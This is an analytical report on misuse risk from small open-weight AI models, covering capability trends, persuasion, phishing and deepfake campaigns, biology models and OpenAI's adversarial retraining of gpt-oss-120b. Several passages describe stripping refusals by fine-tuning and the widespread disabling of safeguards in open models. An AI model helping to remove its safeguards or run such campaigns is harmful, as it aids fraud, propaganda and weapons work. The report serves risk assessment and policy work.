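Developers of newer models have also published WMDP scores, usually for one size at a time. The table combines chemistry results from three sources: Dombrowski and colleagues; the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a Meta programming model; and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from Reflection AI, an American start-up.

| Model | Total parameters | Chemistry score | Corrected for guessing |
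|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 32 billion | 61% | 48% |
| Code World Model | 32 billion | 65% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 73% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 405 billion | 73% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 77% | 69% |
| Beam | 501 billion | 62% | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 77% | 69% |

Larger models generally score higher, but a much smaller model can score about as well. Kimi K3 has 24 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b but scores only about 4 points more, which is within the margin of error that the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives for gpt-oss-120b alone. On biology, gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single data-centre GPU, scored 86%, slightly above the largest Llama-3.

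Beam is an exception, with about 16 times as many parameters as Qwen-2.5 32B but nearly the same chemistry score. This may be because Reflection AI built it mainly for coding, reasoning and agentic work, though differences in how each team ran the test could also explain some of the result. GLM-5.3, another recent open model, scored 78% in the same comparison. The Beam and GLM-5.3 scores are not a controlled test of size, as the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 results are, and a similar series for models released in 2026 would be useful.

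### The same size with different training data

Holding model size fixed makes it easier to separate the effect of training data from that of size. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about those subjects and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests.

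The effect of filtering was also fairly durable. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens about the missing subject, and these models resisted relearning it much better than models with safeguards added after training. An attacker with more data could still succeed. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering therefore has the same weakness as small size, because both limit what a model remembers and a search tool can make up for that.

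According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Their review, which O'Brien co-wrote, also reports that Wallace and colleagues applied one kind of filtering to gpt-oss and found it ineffective. The reviewers suspect that details of the method matter, and that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field. It seems to work less well for narrow topics or for general habits such as refusing requests. They leave open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need stricter filtering.

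These results are a problem for any rule based only on parameter count. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much information about pathogens they contain. A developer could make a large model safer by removing that material from its training data, and someone else could make a small model more dangerous by training it on more of the same material.

### Persuasion

For some harms, a model only has to be good enough to fool or convince an ordinary person, and further improvement adds little to the harm. OpenAI saw signs of this in 2019, when readers found text from the largest GPT-2 hardly more credible than text from the version half its size.

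Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). They had 24 language models write messages about American political issues and showed them to nearly 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of their advantage seemed to come from staying on topic and writing coherently, which the better small models already did. Puri, summarizing the study, says that models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as persuasive as many larger ones.

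Conversation gives a model more chances to use what it knows than a single message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and another team had people discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. Both mattered more than making the model larger. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, but that would not stop a propagandist from using them.

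Users can give an open-weight model specialized training, so a small model may become more persuasive than it was at release. In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If the earlier findings about training carry over, models far smaller than the strongest ones should be able to learn some of that skill.

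### Phishing, cloned voices and sexual deepfakes

Phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, also require competent writing more than deep knowledge. Puri cites a study by Heiding and colleagues (2024) in which Claude 3.5 wrote targeted phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Claude 3.5 isn't small or open, so Puri relies on a public chatbot ranking in which several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it. The ranking is some evidence that small models can write equally persuasive phishing emails, but its voters judge how helpful answers are, and none of the work Puri cites directly compares the small models' phishing emails with Claude's.

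The evidence on voices and faces is more direct, because it comes from tests of small models. In a study by Warren and colleagues, listeners recognized synthetic speech only about 60% of the time. The recordings came from lightweight voice generators, including one with fewer than 10 million parameters, which would take up about 20 megabytes. Bray and colleagues found that people identified fake faces from an image model with fewer than a billion parameters about 60% of the time, when random guessing would have given 50%.

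Sexual deepfakes are the clearest real-world evidence that small models can do serious damage. DeepNude, a 2019 program that turned pictures of clothed people into fake nudes, used a lightweight image model. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies kept circulating after its original site closed. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Withholding larger language models would not reduce either problem, because both involve image models.

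The wider crime figures that Puri cites show that fraud is a large problem, but not how much of it small open models cause. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion in losses from business email scams in 2023, and a security company reported a 1,265% rise in phishing in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Email fraud was common long before language models, and investigators rarely disclose which model, if any, a criminal used.

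### Puri's simulated campaigns

Puri's estimate that ten older data-centre GPUs would be enough for campaigns like these comes from simulating four kinds of attack:

- **Targeted phishing**, based on a 2015 fraud that cost the networking company Ubiquiti more than $46 million. The model writes about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees.
- **A political botnet**, based on about 65,000 tweets from 13,000 automated accounts around the Brexit referendum.
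- **Voice-cloning fraud**, in which the system listens to a victim, writes a reply and speaks it in a cloned voice within a second or two.
- **Sexual deepfakes**, with about 100,000 generated images.

He measured how much processing and memory traffic a range of small text, speech and image models used on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. He then ran each campaign many times, varying the message length, image size and model size (2 to 30 billion parameters). Because a real attacker might also need the model to research victims or reason at length, he raised his upper estimates tenfold.

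One V100 or one high-end Apple desktop chip could handle most of the resulting range. If each of the original campaign's 65,000 tweets took 100 tokens, Gemma 4 31B could write them all in about 28 hours on an RTX 4090 at the card's theoretical top speed, much less than the two weeks the campaign lasted.

Puri also found that one academic experiment with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, used enough computation to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. Any limit on computation strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a good deal of ordinary science.

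Puri's simulation shows that hardware wouldn't stop these campaigns, but it doesn't show that they would work, because it assumes the models are competent. The phishing scenario also assumes that the attacker has already broken into company email accounts, and the botnet needs thousands of accounts that the platform hasn't closed. Getting and keeping those accounts may well be harder than getting the hardware.

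### Biological design models

Parameter counts are an even poorer guide to models that work with biology directly. While a chatbot answers questions about proteins or viruses in ordinary language, a biological design model takes in and produces the sequences or structures themselves. It might suggest a protein that binds to a particular target or predict what a mutation will do. Scientists use such models to develop medicines and vaccines, but some of the same abilities could help someone make a toxin or a pathogen more harmful.

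Many AI models for biology are small. ProteinMPNN, a widely used program for designing protein sequences, has fewer than 2 million parameters. AlphaFold 2, which helped win its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has about 93 million, fewer than the smallest version of GPT-2. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, which reads and writes DNA, is much larger, with up to 40 billion. All three would fit on one GPU at 4 bits per parameter, and the first two would fit on almost any computer.

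Biological design models can be small because they don't have to store languages, history or computer code along with the biology. A model that solves one narrow problem can be the best in the world at it with a thousandth of a chatbot's parameters. Its size therefore doesn't show whether it could perform a dangerous task. Multiple-choice tests like WMDP can't measure this either, because most design models can't process written questions.

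The training data and the task are better guides to a model's harmful abilities than its size. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data so that the model would be poor at working with them. A much smaller model trained mainly on those genomes could be more hazardous than Evo 2, even though it would rank as safer under any rule based on parameter count.

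Design models require more skill to use than a chatbot does. Users have to know which problem to pose, judge whether the proposed sequence makes sense, and then build and test it in a laboratory. A novice would therefore find even a powerful design model hard to use, while an expert team could benefit greatly from one that runs on a laptop.

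## How fast capability moves into smaller models

The size argument assumes that one-GPU models will stay below the dangerous level, but results on general tests don't support that assumption. Epoch AI estimates that the best model that fits on a gaming card matches the world's strongest models from about 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag is probably longer for long unsupervised tasks and rare knowledge, which serious attacks may require, but a longer lag only postpones the problem.

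### How a model gains ability without growing

The simplest way to improve a small model is to train it on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. Developers who expect many people to run a model have reason to go well past that ratio, because a small model is cheap to run however much its training cost. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter has grown about threefold a year since 2022, and that recent models use about 20 times the ratio Hoffmann's team recommended. For a dense model with 31 billion parameters, that would be about 12 trillion tokens. Training methods are also improving, and Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same capability takes about one-sixth as much training compute as it did a year earlier.

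Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model learns from worked solutions that it might never have found by itself. The developer needs the larger model's outputs but not its weights, so even a closed model can be distilled.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A small model may succeed too rarely to learn much this way. *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic, 2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek preferred to apply reinforcement learning to a large model and then distil the result into a small one.

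Both methods worked on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. The scores below come from Epoch AI's collection. The last column is an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines several tests.

| Model | Released | Training | GPQA Diamond | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | starting point | 47% | 26 |
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | January 2025 | distillation from DeepSeek R1 | 62% | 41 |
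| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | mainly reinforcement learning | 59% | 48 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | a new model from LG | 74% | 51 |

All four models have 32 or 33 billion parameters, so size explains none of the 27-point rise on GPQA Diamond in ten months.

Quantization lets a larger model fit on the same GPU, and the loss of accuracy can be negligible. Kahawatungu's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* reports that a 30-billion-parameter model scored 75.4% on GPQA Diamond at 16-bit precision and 75.6% at 4-bit. On a coding test, it scored 51.6% at 16-bit and 52.8% at 4-bit. Both differences are small enough to be noise.

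Stronger compression can reduce a model's performance more. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested a version of Qwen3.8 27B in which each parameter takes one of only three values. The file was only 7.2 GB, but the model scored 12 out of 47 on part of his own test, compared with 19 for the 4-bit version. This was one hobbyist's small test, and the whole loss came from one field of the answers.

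A model can also do better by reasoning for longer, with no change to its weights. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gave Qwen3.8 27B a score of 262 when it answered directly and 303 when it reasoned at the highest setting.

Another way to use inference compute is to make many attempts. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. But the user has to recognize the successful attempt and have the resources to keep trying after failures. A program can check code in seconds, whereas each failed laboratory experiment uses up materials and time.

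Long reasoning also takes memory. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a 24 GB card can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters at 4 bits with 8,000 tokens of context. At 20,000 tokens, the key-value cache more than doubles, which leaves room for only about 11 billion parameters. Designs with smaller caches would leave room for more.

Finally, besides looking up missing facts, tools can run a model's code and show it where the code fails. Rainone and colleagues gave models of 1 to 8 billion parameters a text editor that ran a faulty program after every change and displayed the errors. They first trained the models on about 35,000 examples, which they made by damaging working programs and reversing the damage step by step. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on harder repairs.

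For models of up to 3 billion parameters, this worked better than asking for the answer directly, but training them to reason in ordinary text did not. The programs were short exercises, much simpler than a real attack, but the experiment suggests that feedback from a tool can replace some of the reasoning that a very small model can't do.

### Puri's size trend

Puri measured how quickly the model size needed for a given score falls. He took results for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests, which included mathematics, science questions and following instructions. For each date, he took all the models that had beaten a given average by then and found the 25th percentile of their sizes. For an average score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell at the other four score levels he tried, and the trend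 was similar on each test separately.

His preprint is from January 2026, but its data come from a leaderboard that, according to Epoch AI, ended in February 2025, before most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning. The leaderboard's highest score was 52%, so the tenfold figure describes how quickly middling ability spread to smaller models and may not hold for abilities at the frontier.

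The measure also depends on which models people upload. If hobbyists publish hundreds of variants of one good 8-billion-parameter model, the size at the 25th percentile falls even though nobody has made a smaller model that passes. Puri warns that many developers may have tuned their models to these tests without making them equally useful. Tenfold a year is therefore better treated as a fast scenario than a forecast.

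### When frontier performance reaches a gaming card

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for models that run on one consumer graphics card to match the best models of any size. They counted models as small if they had up to 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the top gaming card, or up to 40 billion after the 32 GB RTX 5090 replaced it. They drew one trend line through the best small models and another through the frontier models, then averaged the time between the lines.

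| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people vote for the better answer) | 12.4 months |

Small models lagged furthest behind the frontier on LM Arena, but their ratings there were rising faster, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models. Somala and Emberson caution that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

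Some of this progress came from hardware, since the higher limit allowed larger models into the comparison. Including them is reasonable for judging what a private person can run, but it makes the improvement at any fixed size look a little faster than it was.

Scores from 2026 suggest that the lag has not changed much, although the tests disagree. In April, according to HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*, Artificial Analysis rated Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B about level with GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

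The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale, implies a longer delay. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, was released in February 2026 and scores 144.9. At 4 bits, a model of that size takes up about 18 GB. The frontier had reached that level about 11 months earlier, in March 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 144.6. But the uncertainty range for the small model's score is 141 to 151, so the lag could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 months.

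### The shorter lag of open models in general

The lag of about four months often quoted for open models is for the best open-weight model of any size, not the best one that fits on a gaming card. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI calculated it in May 2026. The best open-weight models are far too large for a gaming card. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open model in their data, belongs to a family with about a trillion parameters. At 4 bits, its weights would take up about 500 GB.

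For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the index many times from resampled test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the frontier model in at least 5% of the recalculations.

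This standard is generous. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would rise to six months. Six months is also the fairer figure to compare with the 11 months for Qwen 3.5 Flash, because both use the scores themselves. By that comparison, requiring a model to fit on one GPU adds about five months to the lag, though a single small model is weak evidence.

The average gap between open models and the frontier was 8 points. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, so open models have not been catching up by this measure. Epoch estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind in cyber skills.

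Both estimates leave out models that companies keep private. If a company has a much stronger model that it hasn't released, open models are further behind than public scores suggest.

### From a trillion parameters to a gaming card

Suppose a dangerous ability currently requires a model with 1 trillion parameters, and the size needed falls by the same factor every year. The time until a smaller model has the ability is

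months = 12 × log(starting size ÷ target size) ÷ log(yearly factor).

At Puri's tenfold rate, models with 117 billion parameters, the size of gpt-oss-120b, would gain the ability in about 11 months, and models with 31 billion, the size of Gemma 4 31B, would gain it in about 18.

Epoch estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, which implies a slower rate. Compute is proportional to parameters times training tokens, so a developer who keeps the number of tokens fixed can make the model six times smaller each year. If the developer instead keeps the number of tokens per parameter fixed, compute is proportional to the square of the model's size, so the model shrinks by a factor of only √6, or about 2.4, each year.

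| Yearly fall in size | Time to 117 billion | Time to 31 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11 months | 18 months |
| 6 times | 14 months | 23 months |
| 2.4 times | 29 months | 47 months |

The slowest rate is probably an underestimate, because developers have been increasing the number of tokens per parameter. The compute estimate is also uncertain. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixtyfold each year. At that rate, the model needed would become 7.7 times smaller each year even if tokens per parameter stayed fixed.

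Prices provide a rough check on how fast capability moves into smaller models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Cheaper hardware and competition account for some of that fall, so the models that reach that level may well be shrinking more slowly than the price is falling.

Even at the slowest rate in the table, the ability would reach a gaming card within four years, so a rule that exempts models below a fixed parameter count would need frequent review. The calculation assumes that the rate continues and that the ability can fit into 31 billion parameters. The second assumption may be false for an ability that depends on many obscure facts.

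### The best small models of late 2026

In Artificial Analysis' November ranking of open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters, Nanbeige4.3-33B led with 306 points and Qwen3.8 27B had 303. Gemma 4 31B, released in April, scored 254. K2 Horizon 7B scored 263 with less than a quarter of Gemma's parameters. A drop from 31 billion to 7 billion parameters in under eight months is equivalent to about a tenfold drop per year, close to Puri's rate. But this estimate compares only two models, from different developers, and Gemma 4 31B may not have been the most efficient model of its time.

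Small models can also score nearly as high as much larger open ones. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the 27-billion-parameter model was one point behind both GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion), and tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model. None of these was the strongest model available at the time, so the result shows less about how close small models are to the frontier.

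The difference is larger in comparisons with frontier models.

| Test | Model that fits on one card | Score | Larger model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Qwen3.8 27B (August 2026) | 52 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August 2026) | 53 |
| GPQA Diamond | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (August 2026) | 75% | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 85% |
| ECI | Qwen 3.5 Flash (February 2026) | 144.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 156.6 |

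The ECI row is the fairest comparison with the frontier because it compares two models from the same month on one scale. The two models are about 12 points apart, while the best open model of any size trails the frontier by an average of 8 points.

On GPQA Diamond, Nemotron was 10 points behind a model a year older. Its score is about the same as that of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, which would make the lag 20 months, though the two scores come from different testers. Nemotron isn't the best model a gaming card can run, because it uses only 3 billion parameters per token and NVIDIA built it for speed.

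In a talk the same year, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, by late 2027 (AI Engineer, 2026). Model size would have to fall sevenfold each year to get from GLM-5.2's 753 billion parameters to the 40 billion the card can hold. Osman called his forecast conservative, and by Willison's figures Qwen3.8 27B had already come within a point of GLM-5.2 in August 2026. Either small models are improving much faster than Osman expected, or the index doesn't measure some of what the larger model can do.

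### Where small models may be weaker than their scores

Results on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen and so can't train on, suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. If small models have the same extra lag on private tests, it would add about four months to the 11 months estimated from the ECI. The extra lag could be greater for small models, since their developers have more reason to concentrate on a few well-known tests.

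Long tasks can also turn a small difference in reliability into a large difference in results. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of such tasks, while one that is right 95% of the time finishes 8%. The two models would score only 4 points apart on a test of single steps. Tools that catch mistakes reduce this difference, because the model can try again, but many mistakes don't produce an error message.

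In Interconnects, Lambert similarly argues that open models in general tend to keep pace on key benchmarks but can't match the best closed models as agents that work reliably in varied situations. He estimates that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed lab's capability, and he expects the best open models to fall further behind overall. These are his judgements, though the private-test results are consistent with them.

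Smaller models are also likely to be weak on rare knowledge. A search tool can't fully make up for this when the user doesn't know what to look for, or when the knowledge comes from practical experience that nobody has written down.

Benchmarks can overstate what large models can do, too. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the ECI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee. A small model that matches last year's frontier models on benchmarks may therefore be matching models that were less capable than their scores implied.

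### Why a steady gap doesn't keep small models safe

Large models are also improving. In September 2024, the best score on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data was 62%, and Qwen2.5 32B scored 47%. By July 2025, the best score was 87%, and EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74%. The gap narrowed only from 15 points to 13, even though EXAONE scored 12 points above the September 2024 frontier. On the ECI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so small models have to improve at the same rate to stay 11 months behind.

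A steady gap doesn't protect people from many attacks, because the danger depends on what a model can do rather than how close it is to the frontier. If a certain level of skill in biology is enough to help someone make a weapon, that level doesn't rise when a company releases a better model. A one-GPU model could reach it while remaining a year behind the frontier.

The exception is when defenders can use the stronger models first. If they find and fix a software flaw before a small model can exploit it, the attacker needs a more capable model, so a delay of several months is valuable. Stronger models could also help develop vaccines or detect disease outbreaks, but those defences require factories, trials and public money, and may take much longer to build than a small model takes to catch up.

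## Marginal risk and the tests of gpt-oss-120b

Releasing a dangerously capable small model changes little if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. To check this part of the size argument, researchers have to measure what a single release adds. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, which runs on one 80 GB GPU, and found that the model added little, partly because other open models were already about as capable. This result is reassuring about one model in August 2025, but much less so about small models in general.

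### Total risk, uplift and marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the difference it makes to expected harm:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Total risk is the first term alone, so it includes all the harm that would have happened anyway. Uplift is narrower and measures how much more often a person succeeds at a task with the model than without it.

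Suppose a scammer who writes his own emails fools 10 of every 1,000 recipients. He fools 28 with an open model that is already on the internet, and 30 with a newly released one. All 30 count towards total risk. The new model's uplift over writing by hand is 20 victims per 1,000, but its release adds only 2, because he would otherwise have used the older model.

A trial that compares people using a model with people using only a search engine can therefore find a large uplift even when releasing the model adds almost no risk. A release can also add risk when the new model is no better than existing ones but runs on much cheaper hardware, because many more people can use it.

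### Six steps, applied to phishing

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from computer security into six steps for assessing marginal risk. The steps can be applied to phishing with Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on a gaming graphics card at 4 bits per parameter.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what they have. A small gang with one gaming card uses the model to write personal emails to a company's staff and trick them into sending money.
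2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. The FBI's figure for losses to email fraud gives the scale, though it doesn't separate fraud that used AI from fraud that didn't.
3. List the existing defences. Mail services filter suspicious messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and many companies require a second person to approve large payments.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The gang could also use an older open model, a closed chatbot or its own writing. What matters is how much more it steals with Qwen3.8 27B than with the best of those, after the filters have done their work.
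5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Mail services can improve their filters, and they can use open models to do it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. An estimate might assume that filters keep up, or that writing emails is what holds the gang back.

The fourth step is the hardest to complete. Heiding and colleagues compared AI-written emails with those of human experts, and Puri worked out what hardware a campaign needs. We can't work out from either result how much more a gang would steal with one small model than with another. Although total losses could be very high, the difference is probably very small, because the small models already available write fluent emails, and a slightly better one doesn't help the gang open bank accounts to receive the money.

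### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor's team scored seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The exception was a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Hazell's study of phishing clearly described the attackers as unskilled criminals who plan a campaign and use a model to write the messages. But it barely discussed how well email services and operating systems already stop such messages, and didn't address whether an open model would help anyone get past those defenses. Musser showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but didn't show that the propaganda works or that propagandists need more of it. Kapoor and colleagues think that distributing propaganda probably costs much more than writing it. In their study of biological weapons, Gopal and colleagues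 didn't compare a model's help with what a person can find online, and left out existing controls on buying materials.

An incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. The point is that these studies, on their own, didn't show that open models had increased the risk.

In February 2024, Kapoor's team also applied the steps to two cases. In one, they judged the marginal risk of open models for finding software flaws to be low, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They assumed that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence, but Claude Mythos has since made that doubtful.

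They judged the marginal risk for sexual deepfakes to be considerable. People could already fake these pictures with Photoshop, but an image model trained on photographs of one person lets someone with no skill do it. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread isn't feasible. A rule that treated one-GPU models as safe would exempt them, even though they are the clearest case of added harm.

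Later work has filled only part of the gap. Neither Puri nor Dombrowski and colleagues compared the harm with and without a given release. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b came closer to that comparison, at least for biology.

### How OpenAI tested the model

Developers of open models had mostly checked how often a new model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. So before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, they removed its refusals and retrained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and, separately, in cyberattacks. They have not released the resulting models.

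OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b with a strong attacker in mind, one with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars to spend on GPU time. Such an attacker could retrain the model but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch.

They judged absolute danger against OpenAI's "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below this threshold and had treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as having reached it. They judged marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss-120b with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

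### The biology results

The team ran four biology tests of its own. The expert levels in the table are those OpenAI used for comparison.

| Test | Expert level | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers about creating biological threats | about 20% | above experts; level with the other open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | one point above o3; level with Kimi K2 |
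| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | below experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 80th percentile of 12 PhD biologists | below experts and o3; above the other open models |

On the first test, the version OpenAI released scored about zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored above the experts, so the model already had the knowledge and the refusals had concealed it. Anyone who tested only the released version would have badly underestimated the model's knowledge.

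The retrained model did worst at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment, even though the team had trained it specifically for that. A novice in a laboratory would need that kind of help. But these tests, too, consist of written questions, so they can't show whether anyone would succeed in the laboratory.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with the team. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for that comparison.

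Those gaps probably overstate what gpt-oss-120b added. Wallace's team had retrained their own model for biology but not the others, which would presumably have improved with the same training. When they compared the released version of gpt-oss-120b with the other models, all without web browsing, another open model scored at or near its level on most tests. They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it.

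### The cyber results

Cyber training had much less effect. The team used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. On the professional-level challenges, the retrained model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 beat both. The team also built five simulated computer networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. No model they tried, including o3, completed an attack on any of them without hints.

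The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues suggest that extra training on cyber problems didn't help because these weaknesses have little to do with hacking. General progress in working on long tasks could therefore remove them without anyone training a model to attack.

Repeated attempts could make up for some of the model's weakness. The team estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone using their own machines to search published code for flaws might manage that many, but an intruder in a live network would probably be noticed long before then.

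### What the tests say about size

In August 2025, a model that ran on one data-centre GPU was below OpenAI's danger threshold even after expert retraining. That supports the size argument's claim that one-GPU models are too weak to be dangerous, but only for one model at one time. Size explains little of the result. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, yet according to OpenAI no open model was consistently the best in this domain. If hazardous ability rose steeply with parameter count, Kimi K2 should have been well ahead.

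The comparison also left out hardware. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K2 would need at least seven 80 GB GPUs. For someone with a single GPU, gpt-oss-120b was a bigger advance than the scores suggest, unless they were willing to use a larger model through a hosting company. Wallace's team treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, but they acknowledge that how easy a model is to run or retrain could also matter.

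They also warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models could reach the High threshold. The best gaming-card models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months on general tests. If the same lag applied to biology, a gaming-card model would have matched ChatGPT Agent roughly between January and July 2026. The lag may well be longer for rare laboratory knowledge, but the 2025 result shouldn't be applied to current models without a new test.

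According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), assessing the worst case for an open model requires analysing what it could do after malicious retraining, and researchers don't yet know how to estimate that rigorously. Wallace's team may not have reached the worst case, because their training data were limited, they gave the model only basic tools, and they didn't restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text.

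METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the methods and noted another omission. OpenAI didn't ask it to consider what would happen if a richer group, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model heavily and published the result. This leaves a serious gap in the resources argument too, because retraining may cost millions of dollars, but only the first group has to pay, and everyone else can download the new weights. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

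### Many small additions can make a large one

A developer that compares its model only with the best one available can approve a release that adds little, and so can each developer after it. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of hazardous skill, and each new release beats the previous best by 4 points. After eight releases, the best score is 72. The harm might rise by $1 million a year for every point, or there might be none until a model scores 70 and its help becomes good enough to cause $500 million of harm a year.

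| Release | Score | Gain over previous best | Harm added if it rises steadily | Harm added if it starts at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | 4 | $4 million | none |
| Fourth | 56 | 4 | $4 million | none |
| Seventh | 68 | 4 | $4 million | none |
| Eighth | 72 | 4 | $4 million | $500 million |
| All eight | | 32 | $32 million | $500 million |

If harm rises steadily with the score, each developer correctly reports a small addition, but together they add $32 million. If harm starts only at a score of 70, the eighth release adds all of it, and a developer who looks only at the 4-point gain will miss this. We can use a score to estimate harm only if we know roughly where the dangerous level is.

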